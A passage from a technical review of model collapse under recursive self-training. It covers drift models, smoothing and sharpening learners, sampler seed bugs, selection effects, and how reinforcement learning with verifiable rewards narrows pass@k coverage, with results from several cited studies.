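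When the model rewrites only a fraction α of the text in each generation, drift slows, but less than in proportion to α. The variance per generation is α(2 − α) times its value under full replacement, so rewriting a quarter of the text slows drift only to 44% of full speed. This is because the words to keep are also chosen at random, and that choice can lose a rare word too. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in one round of full replacement and a 19% chance when the model rewrites a quarter of the text.

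Riis also analyses a rule in which the old frequencies carry over exactly with weight 1 − α and a fresh batch of M words has weight α. The variance is then α² times its value under full replacement, or about 6% when α is a quarter. Under this rule a word's frequency can shrink, but it cannot reach zero unless α = 1. Two developers who both say they keep three-quarters of their old data could therefore lose words at very different rates if they use different rules.

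Riis then ran the loop on the works of three authors, using trigram models, which choose each word based on the two before it. If that pair never appeared in the training text, the model "backs off" to the previous word alone, or to overall word frequencies if that fails too. The table shows how much of the original material remained after 12 generations.

| Author | Words of text | Vocabulary left, α = 0.25 | Vocabulary left, α = 0.5 | Vocabulary left, α = 1 | Three-word sequences left, α = 1 |
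|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 4.0 million | 86.0% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Jane Austen | 601,000 | 84.7% | 81.9% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Charles Darwin | 356,000 | 82.5% | 80.8% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

Under full replacement, more than half of each author's vocabulary disappeared in 12 generations. The Doyle collection is 11 times as long as the Darwin collection, but its models kept only slightly more of their vocabulary. More text makes existing words less likely to disappear, but it also adds new rare words. The Doyle collection has about 55,000 distinct words, compared with about 15,600 for Darwin, and many of them still occur only once or twice.

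Three-word sequences disappeared faster than single words. A sequence survives only if all its words survive and the model puts them together again. But a model that backs off to shorter contexts can still produce a lost sequence by chance. Riis argues that backing off also makes the writing more generic, because many phrases share those contexts.

The results for partial replacement do not fit the random-retention rule well. Under that rule, a word that occurs once has about a 27% chance of lasting 12 generations when α is a quarter, compared with 14% under full replacement. In most long texts, at least a third of the distinct words occur only once. Losing those words at the predicted rate should by itself leave less than 80% of the vocabulary, but the models kept between 82% and 86%, possibly because the loop kept much the same block of text every time, so the original words in that block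 were never at risk.

In a further test, Riis added rare spelling variants to the Austen text. Repeated copying reduced the variants in favour of the standard spellings, as an editor might want, but it also removed rare words that Austen had used. Drift depends only on how many copies of a word or spelling there are, so it removes valuable rare words as well as mistakes.

In models that use context, copying can also end in a repeating pattern. Crutchfield and Whalen give the example of a source that alternates between 0 and 1. Every learner in the chain infers the same alternation from its sample, so the process reaches a fixed state in which both symbols remain equally common.

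### Many prompts, few examples each

A large training set can still contain few examples of each context. Seddik and colleagues point out that collapse in their word predictor depends on N, the number of samples for a single context. With many contexts, N is small and the predictions for each context collapse quickly.

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 answers per generation, ten for each of 1,000 prompts, and the model treats every prompt separately. At first, 1% of the answers to each prompt are proofs by contradiction. After one generation, about 90% of the prompts have no such proof among their ten answers. After about 20 generations, a typical prompt has only one kind of answer left. By the takeover rule, that answer is a proof by contradiction for about 1% of the prompts, or ten of the 1,000.

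Drift can then no longer remove the behaviour as a whole, because every prompt has settled on a single answer. If the model had kept one pooled list of answers for all prompts, it would have preserved variety for far longer, but the behaviour would have had a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. With separate lists, an overall count of proofs by contradiction would not show the loss of variety, but a count of distinct answers per prompt would. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so it lies somewhere between one pooled list and a thousand separate ones.

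## What trained networks add to plain copying

The formulas for plain copying assume that each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample, and that the sample consists of independent draws from the old model. A neural network can break the first assumption because it generalises from its examples instead of storing them, and the software that generates its outputs can break the second. In some experiments both assumptions hold and the formulas predict the loss of types well. In others, variety disappears much sooner, much later or in a different way.

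### A network that behaves like a copier

The closest match is the small network of Benati and colleagues, which lost the first of its 30 states after 310.5 generations on average. It had two hidden layers of 50 units each, took the current state as input and gave a probability for each possible next state. The largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions of loss times was 6 percentage points with 100,000 samples per generation, 9 with 50,000 and 10 with 20,000.

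None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the test could have missed a network that lost its states somewhat faster or slower than a copier. The reported p-values correspond to a comparison of two sets of 100 times, in which a gap is significant only if it reaches about 19 points.

The task also made the network likely to copy its training data closely. Its 50 hidden units were enough to give each of the 30 possible inputs its own set of output probabilities. With 100,000 samples, the average state had more than 3,000 recorded transitions. Cross-entropy training pushes such a network towards the observed frequencies, as it does with the next-word predictor of Seddik and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent adds little error of its own when a network can store every frequency. Benati and colleagues write that their law predicts, for any model, when rare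 events vanish, but they tested only one architecture.

### Smoothing and sharpening

Gilestro ran several architectures through the same loop, using a list of types whose true frequencies were known. The control, a histogram that only stores frequencies, behaved exactly like the Wright–Fisher process. The two smoothing learners, a recurrent network and a feedforward network that both generate sequences, lost variety more slowly than the control because items they had lost could return. They also kept producing spurious items.

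The image model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and generates new images from random codes. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. In each generation, a new copy of the network trained only on digits generated by the previous copy. Within 15 generations, the number of kinds counted by an independent classifier fell from 30 to one, leaving only a blurred shape.

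Drift cannot explain a collapse this fast. A plain copier with a training set of N images takes about 2N generations to reach a single type, so it would do so in 15 generations only if N were about eight.

Gilestro reproduces both departures by adding one setting to the copying step. The setting is a mutation rate for the smoothing networks, at which outputs randomly change into other types, and a temperature for the image model. Gilestro therefore describes a trained network as "Wright-Fisher plus a signed, measurable bias". But this bias has to be measured on the network itself, so the copying law alone is not enough to predict how the network will behave.

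A larger sample also delays loss from bias much less than loss from drift. Suppose a sharpening learner reduces the frequency of a rare behaviour by 10% in every generation, and the first sample contains 1,000 instances. With drift alone, the behaviour would have a 50% chance of disappearing within about 2,900 generations. With the 10% reduction, the expected count falls below one after 66 generations. A sample 100 times as large would make drift 100 times slower, but the expected count under the 10% reduction would fall below one only 44 generations later.

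*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a bias of this kind in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Over eight generations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the images lost more and more fine detail. The loss grew fastest when each generation contained little fresh real data. The paper attributes the loss to the trained sampler's blurring, which accumulates over generations.

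### Why counting the survivors misleads

The number of types with a positive probability is a natural measure of what remains in a plain copier, but it is almost useless for a smoothing learner. If a behaviour began at one in a thousand and the network now gives it one chance in a billion, it still counts as a survivor, although a user would have to generate about a billion outputs to find one example. In Gilestro's recurrent network, the count of surviving rare items did not even rise steadily as the share of real data increased.

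Gilestro therefore measures smoothing learners by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model. This is the sum of p log(p/q) over all types, where p is the type's true probability and q is the probability the model gives it. It detects when a network keeps every type but in the wrong proportions.

This measure is also insensitive to changes in a single rare behaviour, though, because each term is multiplied by p. The fall from one in a thousand to one in a billion adds about 0.014 to the sum, using natural logarithms, while a common type's fall from 50% to 40% adds about 0.11. Tracking a particular rare behaviour therefore requires estimating its frequency directly.

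Measures of variety can move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on its own text for nine generations, with five random seeds. The starting texts were five books from Project Gutenberg. When the training text was sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the ninth generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original model in a sample of 13,000 words. Yet its collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits, so the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by almost half.

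In a plain copier that chance rises on average, because diversity (H) shrinks in every generation. GPT-2 lost rare words, as a copier would, but it also used its most common words less. A single number for smoothing or sharpening cannot describe both changes. Srivastava also found that fine-tuning on human text can produce the same combination even while the model gets better at predicting text, so the combination alone is not a sign of damage.

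### Where a learner with a prior ends up

A simple smoothing learner adds one imaginary example of every type to its training data before it computes frequencies. If there are K types and n real draws from the old model, a type with probability p then has an expected new frequency of

(np + 1)/(n + K).

With 10,000 outputs and 1,000 types, a type at 10% falls to 9.1% on average in one generation, and a type at one in 100,000 rises to about one in 10,000. Every type's average frequency moves towards 1/K, here 0.1%. The gap halves in about seven generations, and less than 1% of it is left after 50. No type disappears permanently, but the frequencies stop reflecting the original data.

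The imaginary examples act as a prior, an assumption that the learner brings to the data. In ordinary statistics, a prior matters less as the sample grows. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that this is not true when a model trains on its own outputs. The paper studies exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the coin flip and the Poisson distribution. Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, fits one of these by making certain averages under the model equal to those in the sample.

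Without a prior, the expected value of each such average in the next generation equals its present value, which makes the average a martingale. If it is also bounded, it must eventually settle at a value where it can no longer fluctuate, as when a coin gives only heads. The same argument shows why a plain copier ends up with a single type.

With a prior, the parameters θ of the model can instead keep fluctuating for ever. Suppose each generation also includes m samples from an outside source q. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run distribution of the parameters:

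long-run density of θ ∝ prior(θ)² × exp(−2m × D(q, θ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source to the model. The number of synthetic samples does not appear. Sampling error adds a variance proportional to 1/n in each generation, and the prior pulls the parameters by an amount that is also proportional to 1/n. A larger sample weakens both equally, so the chain reaches the same balance more slowly. In the example with 1,000 types, raising the sample from 10,000 to ten million stretches the seven generations to about 7,000 but leaves the destination unchanged.

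Jangjoo and colleagues checked the formula on a model of ten interacting magnets, each pointing up or down, with bell-curve priors on its two parameters. The parameters followed the predicted distribution over ten million generations, with samples of both 50 and 400.

If m is zero, the formula contains only the prior. A chain of this kind keeps some variety, but the original data do not influence which variety it keeps. It can therefore lose the original frequency of a rare behaviour without losing all variety.

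Not every prior prevents collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, with a prior that favoured small means, and the chain still ended with a mean of zero. The fitted mean is the total count divided by slightly more than the sample size, so a sample of zeros gives a mean of zero, and the next sample is all zeros too. The imaginary examples work because they give absent types some probability, which this prior does not do. A single outside example per generation prevented collapse in this Poisson model and in a version of the magnet model.

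The analysis assumes many more samples than parameters, which rules out most neural networks. A network also seldom has a prior that anyone can write down, but it does have a starting point. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' shared prior. Guo, Wu and Yiu self-trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about seven billion parameters each, for ten generations. They restarted from the same base model each generation so that every learner began with the same biases.

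Without filtering, a score for how closely sentence structure followed meaning rose to 0.47 by generation three and fell to 0.31 by generation ten. Drift has no preferred direction, so it does not predict this rise and fall in the average over repeated runs. However, the experiment's standard settings included a temperature of 0.8, truncated sampling and three epochs (passes through the data) per generation, so the base model's biases may not be the only cause of the trend.

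### Why one exact pass is neutral

At the start of self-training, gradient updates do not favour common outputs over rare ones. Each training example pushes the model to make that example more probable, and common outputs occur more often among the examples, but the effects cancel.

Suppose a model answers A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, and a single number, the logit, sets the balance between them. An example of A raises the logit by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. An example of B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. The rare answer pushes nine times as hard but appears one-ninth as often, so the average change is

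0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same holds for any model whose outputs y have probabilities p(y):

average gradient = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The second step holds because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. The argument requires exact samples from the current model. It also concerns only the average update, so a particular sample can still move the model in either direction.

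Those random movements bring drift back. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which every step trains the current model on new outputs drawn from it. The parameters form a martingale, but the updates have a positive variance. They prove that the expected entropy of the outputs falls at each step, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update. A concave curve bends downwards, so equal moves to either side lower its average height.

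They also reversed the sign of the training signal, so that each step made the sampled outputs less probable. The theorem again predicts a fall in expected entropy, because the average update is still zero and its variance still positive. This holds even though common outputs now receive the most penalties, which might be expected to spread the outputs out. In their experiment, they saw occasional sharp drops in entropy, as they had expected.

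The concavity condition limits how far the theorem applies to rare behaviours. In the two-answer model, entropy is a concave function of the logit only while the rarer answer has a probability above about 18%. Below that, small random changes in the logit slightly raise the expected entropy. A gradient step also never sets a probability to exactly zero, so this model can make B very rare but cannot lose it irrevocably, as a copier can.

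Gradient training can also make drift much slower. A plain copier moves all the way from the old frequency to the frequency in the new sample. If training moves the model only a tenth of that distance, the variance per generation is a hundredth of the copier's. The same arithmetic applies to the Riis rule that carries over old word frequencies exactly, with a fixed weight.

### Two epochs and a truncated sampler

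*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the zero-gradient argument on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the model gave one short answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions and was then trained on those answers. The standard version of this loop broke the argument's conditions in two ways.

First, the model trained on every answer for two epochs. The first epoch moves the model towards the answers it happened to give. By the second, those answers are no longer a fresh sample from the model, and training on them again pushes it further in the same direction.

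Second, it used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95. At each word or word piece, this method keeps the most probable candidates until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. If the leading candidate has a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always picks it, and a rare continuation cannot appear at that position however many answers the developer collects. The leading candidate met this threshold at 73% of positions in the first round and 90% after five rounds, so the truncation became stricter as the model's probabilities became more concentrated.

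The table gives the average share of the model's entropy that remained after each round.

| Training on each answer | Sampling | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two epochs | Top-p 0.95 | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two epochs | Exact | 85.6% | 1 |
| One epoch | Top-p 0.95 | 94.4% | 3 |
| One epoch | Exact | 100.3% | 1 |

Under the standard loop, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds, a loss of 60%. With one epoch and exact sampling, it went from 0.292 to 0.296. Repeating the training data reduced entropy more than truncating the sampling did, and a control run suggests that the extra training steps were only part of the reason. In that run, the model trained for two epochs on a random half of the answers, which takes as many steps as one epoch on all of them, and kept 88.1% of its entropy per round.

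The flat result comes from a single run, but it agrees with the theory, and the three other conditions fall in the expected order. A plain copier that kept a separate list for each question would have only one answer per list, so after one round it would repeat that answer forever. By contrast, even the standard loop kept about four-fifths of the entropy each round, so the network's shared weights preserved much variety that the 3,000 answers did not contain.

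Despite this change, accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7% over five rounds of the standard loop. Among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, however, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. In the run with one epoch and exact sampling, entropy stayed flat, but the model's confidence on those questions, which was calibrated at the start, ended about seven percentage points below its accuracy. Sumit and colleagues did not track individual rare answers, which could disappear without much effect on average entropy.

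### Outputs that share their random numbers

Exact sampling does not guarantee a representative batch if the outputs depend on one another. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a case in which each output was a correct sample on its own but the batch as a whole was badly distorted.

Liu and Han had their models continue the openings of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraphs in each generation. They used a filter to select 2,100 of the continuations and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct across 800 continuations.

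The distortion came from the random seed, the number that initialises a random number generator. To pick each token, the generation software, vLLM, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by that token's random number, and chooses the token with the largest result. Over many independent draws, this chooses each token in proportion to its probability. But if a developer gives one seed to a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random numbers at the same position in every text. A token with a very small random number at position 14 is then chosen there in many of the texts, whatever their subject.

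If a token has probability p and its random number is x, it wins in about

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of the texts that share the number. With p = 5% and x = 0.05, that is 39% of them. In one batch from StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the word "in" appeared at position 14 in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about five expected.

Liu and Han compared four rules for assigning seeds. The last two columns show the share of distinct four-word sequences at the start and after three generations.

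| Seed rule | Whole batch shares a seed | Seeds repeat every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Yes | Yes | 98.1% → 15.2% | 98.3% → 5.1% |
| Fresh | Yes | No | 98.1% → 95.5% | 98.3% → 98.1% |
| Fixed per request | No | Yes | 99.9% → 99.8% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Independent | No | No | 99.9% → 99.9% | 99.9% → 100.0% |

The rapid collapse required the texts to share a seed and each generation to reuse it. Training makes the selected tokens more probable, so reusing the same random numbers in the next generation selects those tokens in even more texts. The meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in two of the 800 texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and all 800 in successive generations. Across seven models from five families, reusing the seed reduced the share of distinct sequences to between 4.5% and 38% after three generations,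 compared with 98% or more with independent seeds.

In a particle filter, the equivalent mistake would be to place all N resampling points at the same random position on the line of weights, so that every pick copied the same particle. Each pick would still select particle i with probability wᵢ, so checking picks one at a time would not reveal the error. The damage is less extreme in language models when the prompts differ, because a token's probability varies from text to text.

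In Liu and Han's simplified model, a rare token has the same probability in every text, and sharing the random numbers across a pool of 2,100 texts multiplies the variance of the token's frequency at one position by about a thousand. At that position, the pool is equivalent to about two independent texts. The n in the copying law is the number of independent draws, which cannot be inferred from the size of a training file.

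Using a new shared seed in each generation stops the repetition but leaves this extra variance. One phrase in StableLM-3B grew from nothing to 15% of texts by generation eight, and one in Minitron-4B reached 30%. At a temperature of 0.7, however, replaying the seed made almost no difference in the two StableLM models over six generations. Liu and Han suggest that fewer tokens at this temperature have the moderate probabilities at which a lucky random number can get them selected.

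By the third generation, the distortion was also in the weights, so correcting the sampler at that point did not fully remove it. When Liu and Han gave the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B a separate seed for each text, the share of distinct sequences recovered to 82%, but the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of them.

Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in published work by Kazdan and colleagues, whose pipeline trained Gemma-2-27B on its own outputs. The pipeline sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded configuration. In the data released for one iteration, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not establish how much this affected the study's results, and they did not check other reports of fast collapse.

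A developer can easily check whether texts are sampled independently by looking at whether the code gives one seed to a whole batch and whether the seed changes between generations. The developer can also check how many texts start with the same words. In five of the models, between 6% and 9% of the texts written under a shared seed began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% under separate seeds. To fix the problem, the developer can derive a different seed for every text from the generation number and the request's position in the batch.

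### Incoherent text with a high diversity score

With independent seeds, five of the eight models Liu and Han tested changed slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their texts under a separate model had risen by between a third and about 100%. The other three models still became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third, when 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B declined more slowly into lists of words and sudden changes of language. In the third generation, the share of distinct sequences was still above 98% in all three because the nonsense differed from text to text.

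Plain copying cannot produce this incoherence, which is also hard to reconcile with the results of Sumit and colleagues, whose version of Qwen3-1.7B answered questions almost as accurately after five rounds as before. But the two loops differed in many ways. Sumit and colleagues collected answers of at most 32 tokens and trained only a small set of added weights. Liu and Han collected continuations of up to 128 tokens and retrained all the weights of the base version of the model. They also penalised repeated words during generation, so their outputs were not exact samples from the model and the zero-gradient argument did not apply. Training on such text could teach a model to avoid the common words that sentences need, but Liu and Han did not test whether the penalties, or anything else in their method, caused the incoherence.

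## When selection decides what is copied

Most developers who train a model on its own outputs keep only some of them, such as the answers that pass a test or the images that users prefer. This selection corresponds to weighting in a particle filter, and it can remove a rare behaviour much faster than drift can.

### Keep rates as weights

Suppose a developer generates N outputs and keeps each output x with probability r(x). If a behaviour has frequency p and its instances survive at rate r, about Npr of them remain. The total number of survivors is N times the average keep rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives

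new frequency = p × r ÷ (average keep rate).

Particle weights follow the same rule: a particle's expected share of the next set is its own weight divided by the total.

If a filter keeps a behaviour half as often as everything else, the behaviour's odds halve in every round. A behaviour that starts at a frequency of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. These fall to 1 to 198 after one round and to 1 to 12,672 after seven, which is a frequency below 0.01%.

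The sample size N does not appear in this calculation. With 10,000 outputs per round, the behaviour's expected count falls below one in the seventh round. Drift alone would take about 290 rounds to give it an even chance of disappearing. A larger sample helps little, as with a sharpening learner. With a million outputs per round, the expected count still falls below one in the fourteenth round. Unequal weights also speed up drift among the survivors because they lower the effective sample size.

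A filter can remove a behaviour even if the developer doesn't object to it. For example, a filter that favours short answers removes proofs by contradiction if they tend to be long.

### Low temperature as self-weighting

A developer who applies no filter may still be selecting outputs. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.8 the power is 1.25, which is the same as giving an output with probability p a weight of p^0.25. The weights therefore depend on the model's own probabilities, and more common outputs get larger weights.

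If there are two kinds of output and each model copies its training data exactly, each round also raises the odds between them to the power 1.25. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 312, then 1 to 1,300, 1 to 7,900, 1 to 74,000 and, after five rounds, about 1 to 1.2 million. Selection grows stronger as the behaviour gets rarer. The rare kind is kept at 32% of the common kind's rate in the first round but only 6% in the fifth.

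Two equally common kinds of output have equal weights, so temperature alone favours neither. But once drift makes one slightly more common, a low temperature amplifies the difference. Language models apply temperature to each token, not to whole texts, so the effect on a real behaviour depends on how many improbable tokens it needs. Xie and Hu list other settings that make rare outputs rarer, including a small top-p threshold and a small top-k (the fixed number of candidates for each token).

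### Evidence and targets

In the boat example, the weights come from new bearings, which are evidence from outside the particle filter. The weights move the particles towards a defined target, the correct distribution given all the bearings so far. A reward or quality filter sets its own target, which need not resemble the distribution of the original data.

A particle filter also uses each bearing only once. If a programming error applied the same bearing in every round, the particles would cluster around the positions that fit it best, as they would if many independent bearings had given the same reading. Similarly, if a developer applies the same quality filter in every generation, a behaviour's frequency after t generations is proportional to its original frequency multiplied by rᵗ.

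Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process ends. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images enter a public dataset. In their model, users choose among K images with probabilities proportional to e^reward. When K is large, e^reward replaces r in the formula above. Selection is weaker when K is small, because an image's frequency can grow at most K-fold in a round.

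When selection favours outputs with higher reward, the model provably converges to those with the highest reward, in the proportions they had at the start, provided the first model gave them some probability. A rare behaviour that ties for the highest reward therefore becomes more common, while a common one that scores slightly lower eventually vanishes. The proof ignores sampling error, so drift would still change the proportions of the tied outputs.

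They also connect this loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which balances a reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For large K, t rounds of curated retraining give the same result as a single optimisation with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each further round has the effect of weakening the penalty.

If half of each training set is real data, the behaviour that the filter keeps half as often settles at about 0.67% instead of disappearing.

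Riis compares two ways of selecting the text that later models learn from. The models predict words using a short memory, and look a few words ahead before choosing the next one. "Descriptive" publication includes whatever the models generate. Riis proves that its only stable outcomes are "shallow" texts, whose statistics a model with the same short memory could reproduce without looking ahead. "Normative" publication rewards qualities such as correctness or novelty, and the text can then keep structure that a short-memory model cannot reproduce.

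In a test with five symbols, Riis measured the gap between the published text and the best short-memory imitation of it. Descriptive publication reduced the gap to almost zero within 40 generations. The text also stabilised under the normative rule, but a gap of 2.57 bits remained, out of a possible 4.64.

This result concerns structure, but a text can keep its structure and still lose variety. When Riis applied a lookahead filter to the Conan Doyle models, they ran longer before falling back on shorter contexts, but their text became more repetitive. Riis also points out that selecting finished work removes failed attempts and intermediate steps. A later model may therefore learn to reproduce a correct proof but be trained on few examples of someone abandoning a wrong approach, which is a rare and useful behaviour.

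### Weights that protect rare outcomes

Weights can also favour rare outcomes, as in rare-event splitting, a simulation method that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how much radiation gets through thick shielding. If the boat has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting onto a distant reef, a thousand simulated boats would almost certainly all miss it.

With splitting, an engineer draws five lines between the boat and the reef, dividing the route into six stages. The lines are spaced so that a boat that starts a stage has a 10% chance of finishing it. About 100 of the 1,000 boats reach the first line. The engineer copies each of them ten times, continues the simulation with the new set of 1,000, and does the same at each later line. After the sixth stage, about 100 boats are on the reef. The engineer then estimates the probability of hitting the reef by multiplying together the fractions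 of boats that finished each stage. If a boat's chances depend only on which line it has reached, the typical error is about a quarter of the true value.

The final stage makes the reef 100,000 times as common as it should be, but the engineer knows how much copying took place and corrects for it. Curated self-training usually lacks this correction, so the model learns the altered frequencies.

A developer could keep a larger share of a rare behaviour's examples and correct for this with weights in training. Suppose 1% of outputs are proofs by contradiction, and the developer keeps all of them but only a tenth of the other outputs. A training set of 1,000 then contains about 92 such proofs instead of ten. If each of the other outputs counts ten times as much in training, the proofs' weighted frequency stays at 1%, but the behaviour is much less likely to disappear by chance because there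 are more examples of it.

Splitting protects the rare outcome from being lost, but it does not protect the variety within it. In the reef example, only about 29 of the 1,000 original boats have descendants that reach the reef.

### Correct answers over many attempts

Developers deliberately select for some rare behaviours, such as correct answers to hard problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers measure how many problems the model can still solve with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

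In theory, this selection should protect rare correct answers. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that exact reweighting by a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor of at least one. Pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k. Such reweighting can even increase variety. If it raises the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 50%, the outputs become more evenly spread.

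Experiments often find the opposite. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this. In each round, models attempted every maths problem k times, and the researchers trained the original model on only the correct solutions. Easy problems supplied many examples and hard ones few or none, so the training data shifted towards easy problems. With one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models did worse than after training on the original human-written data. With more attempts they improved, but the gains stopped after the third round. Adding a reference solution for every problem the model had failed to solve improved results at every k tested.

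Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a separate training run, one-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

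Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the starting model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. It still solved fewer problems than the starting model at large k, so its sharper sampling does not fully explain the loss.

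Wu and colleagues recorded which questions each model could solve in up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects. The starting model solved 2,563 questions at least once. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, failed to solve 175 of these but solved 48 that the starting model had not. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may or may not be solved in a given test. But if training had made no difference, gains and losses would have been about equal. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons between models, though the numbers were small for the 14-billion-parameter models, such as 23 losses and 8 gains.

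### How a rewarded answer can disappear

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the losses to small samples. Training often uses only about eight attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. A large evaluation with 256 attempts, however, would include at least one success 92% of the time.

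The common RLVR algorithm GRPO scores each attempt against the average for its group. If all eight attempts fail, they score the same and the problem provides no direct training signal, while training on other problems still changes the shared weights. A group with no successes resembles a particle filter that has drawn no particle near the true position, so later bearings have no particle there to give more weight. A network can still recover, because the probability of the correct answer does not fall to exactly zero.

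Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics, using three random seeds. One-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Average pass@256 across all problems barely changed, but it fell by 39 points on problems that the starting model solved less than 10% of the time yet had a good chance of solving within 256 attempts.

Zhou then tested a remedy. If the starting model failed all eight attempts at a problem, training on that problem used no reward and only penalised departures from the starting model. With this change, the 39-point loss became a gain of about two points, and one-attempt accuracy rose further, to 29.0%.

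In a single run, leaving these problems out of training reduced the loss to 12 points. If they had provided no signal, leaving them out should have made little difference. Some of the loss therefore probably came from occasional training signals on these problems, for example when a lucky success reinforced one solution and made others less likely. The rest would have come from training on other problems, which changes the same weights.

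In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) shows that sharing alone can cause losses, even without sampling error. Suppose a model has two strategies and uses each half the time. Strategy A solves 70% of problems and strategy B solves the other 30%. A filter that keeps only correct answers then keeps 70% of A's answers and 30% of B's. After three rounds, the model uses A 93% of the time. Its success rate with one attempt rises from 50% to 67%, but its success rate with four attempts falls from 94% to 78%, because it rarely tries B on the problems that need it.

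Every correct answer earns the same reward here, but B earns it less often. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any gain in average one-attempt success must lower the chance of solving some problem. If each problem had its own policy, exact training would never reduce pass@k. The model assumes a fixed list of strategies, like a particle filter that reweights its particles but never moves them, so it cannot represent a network that learns a new strategy.

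### When coverage grows

Other studies find that coverage can grow. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used three rounds of training. In each round, they gave a model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, trained the first model on those solutions and continued with GRPO.

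In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They fine-tuned it on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with partial credit. For example, an attempt that compiled but failed a test scored more than one that did not compile. Of the 300 test problems, the model solved 33 after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed one that it had previously solved.

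The table shows how pass@256 changed from the starting model in each experiment. Because the tasks and starting models differ, only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Training | Change in pass@256 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Minerva | Reinforcement learning | −8.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, Minerva | Fine-tuning on written solutions | +3.7 |
| Zhou | GRPO | −0.8 |
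| Zhou | GRPO, staying close to the starting model on risky problems | +3.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | −0.5 |
| Cai and colleagues | GRPO with some teacher solutions | +9.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with partial credit | +10.6 |

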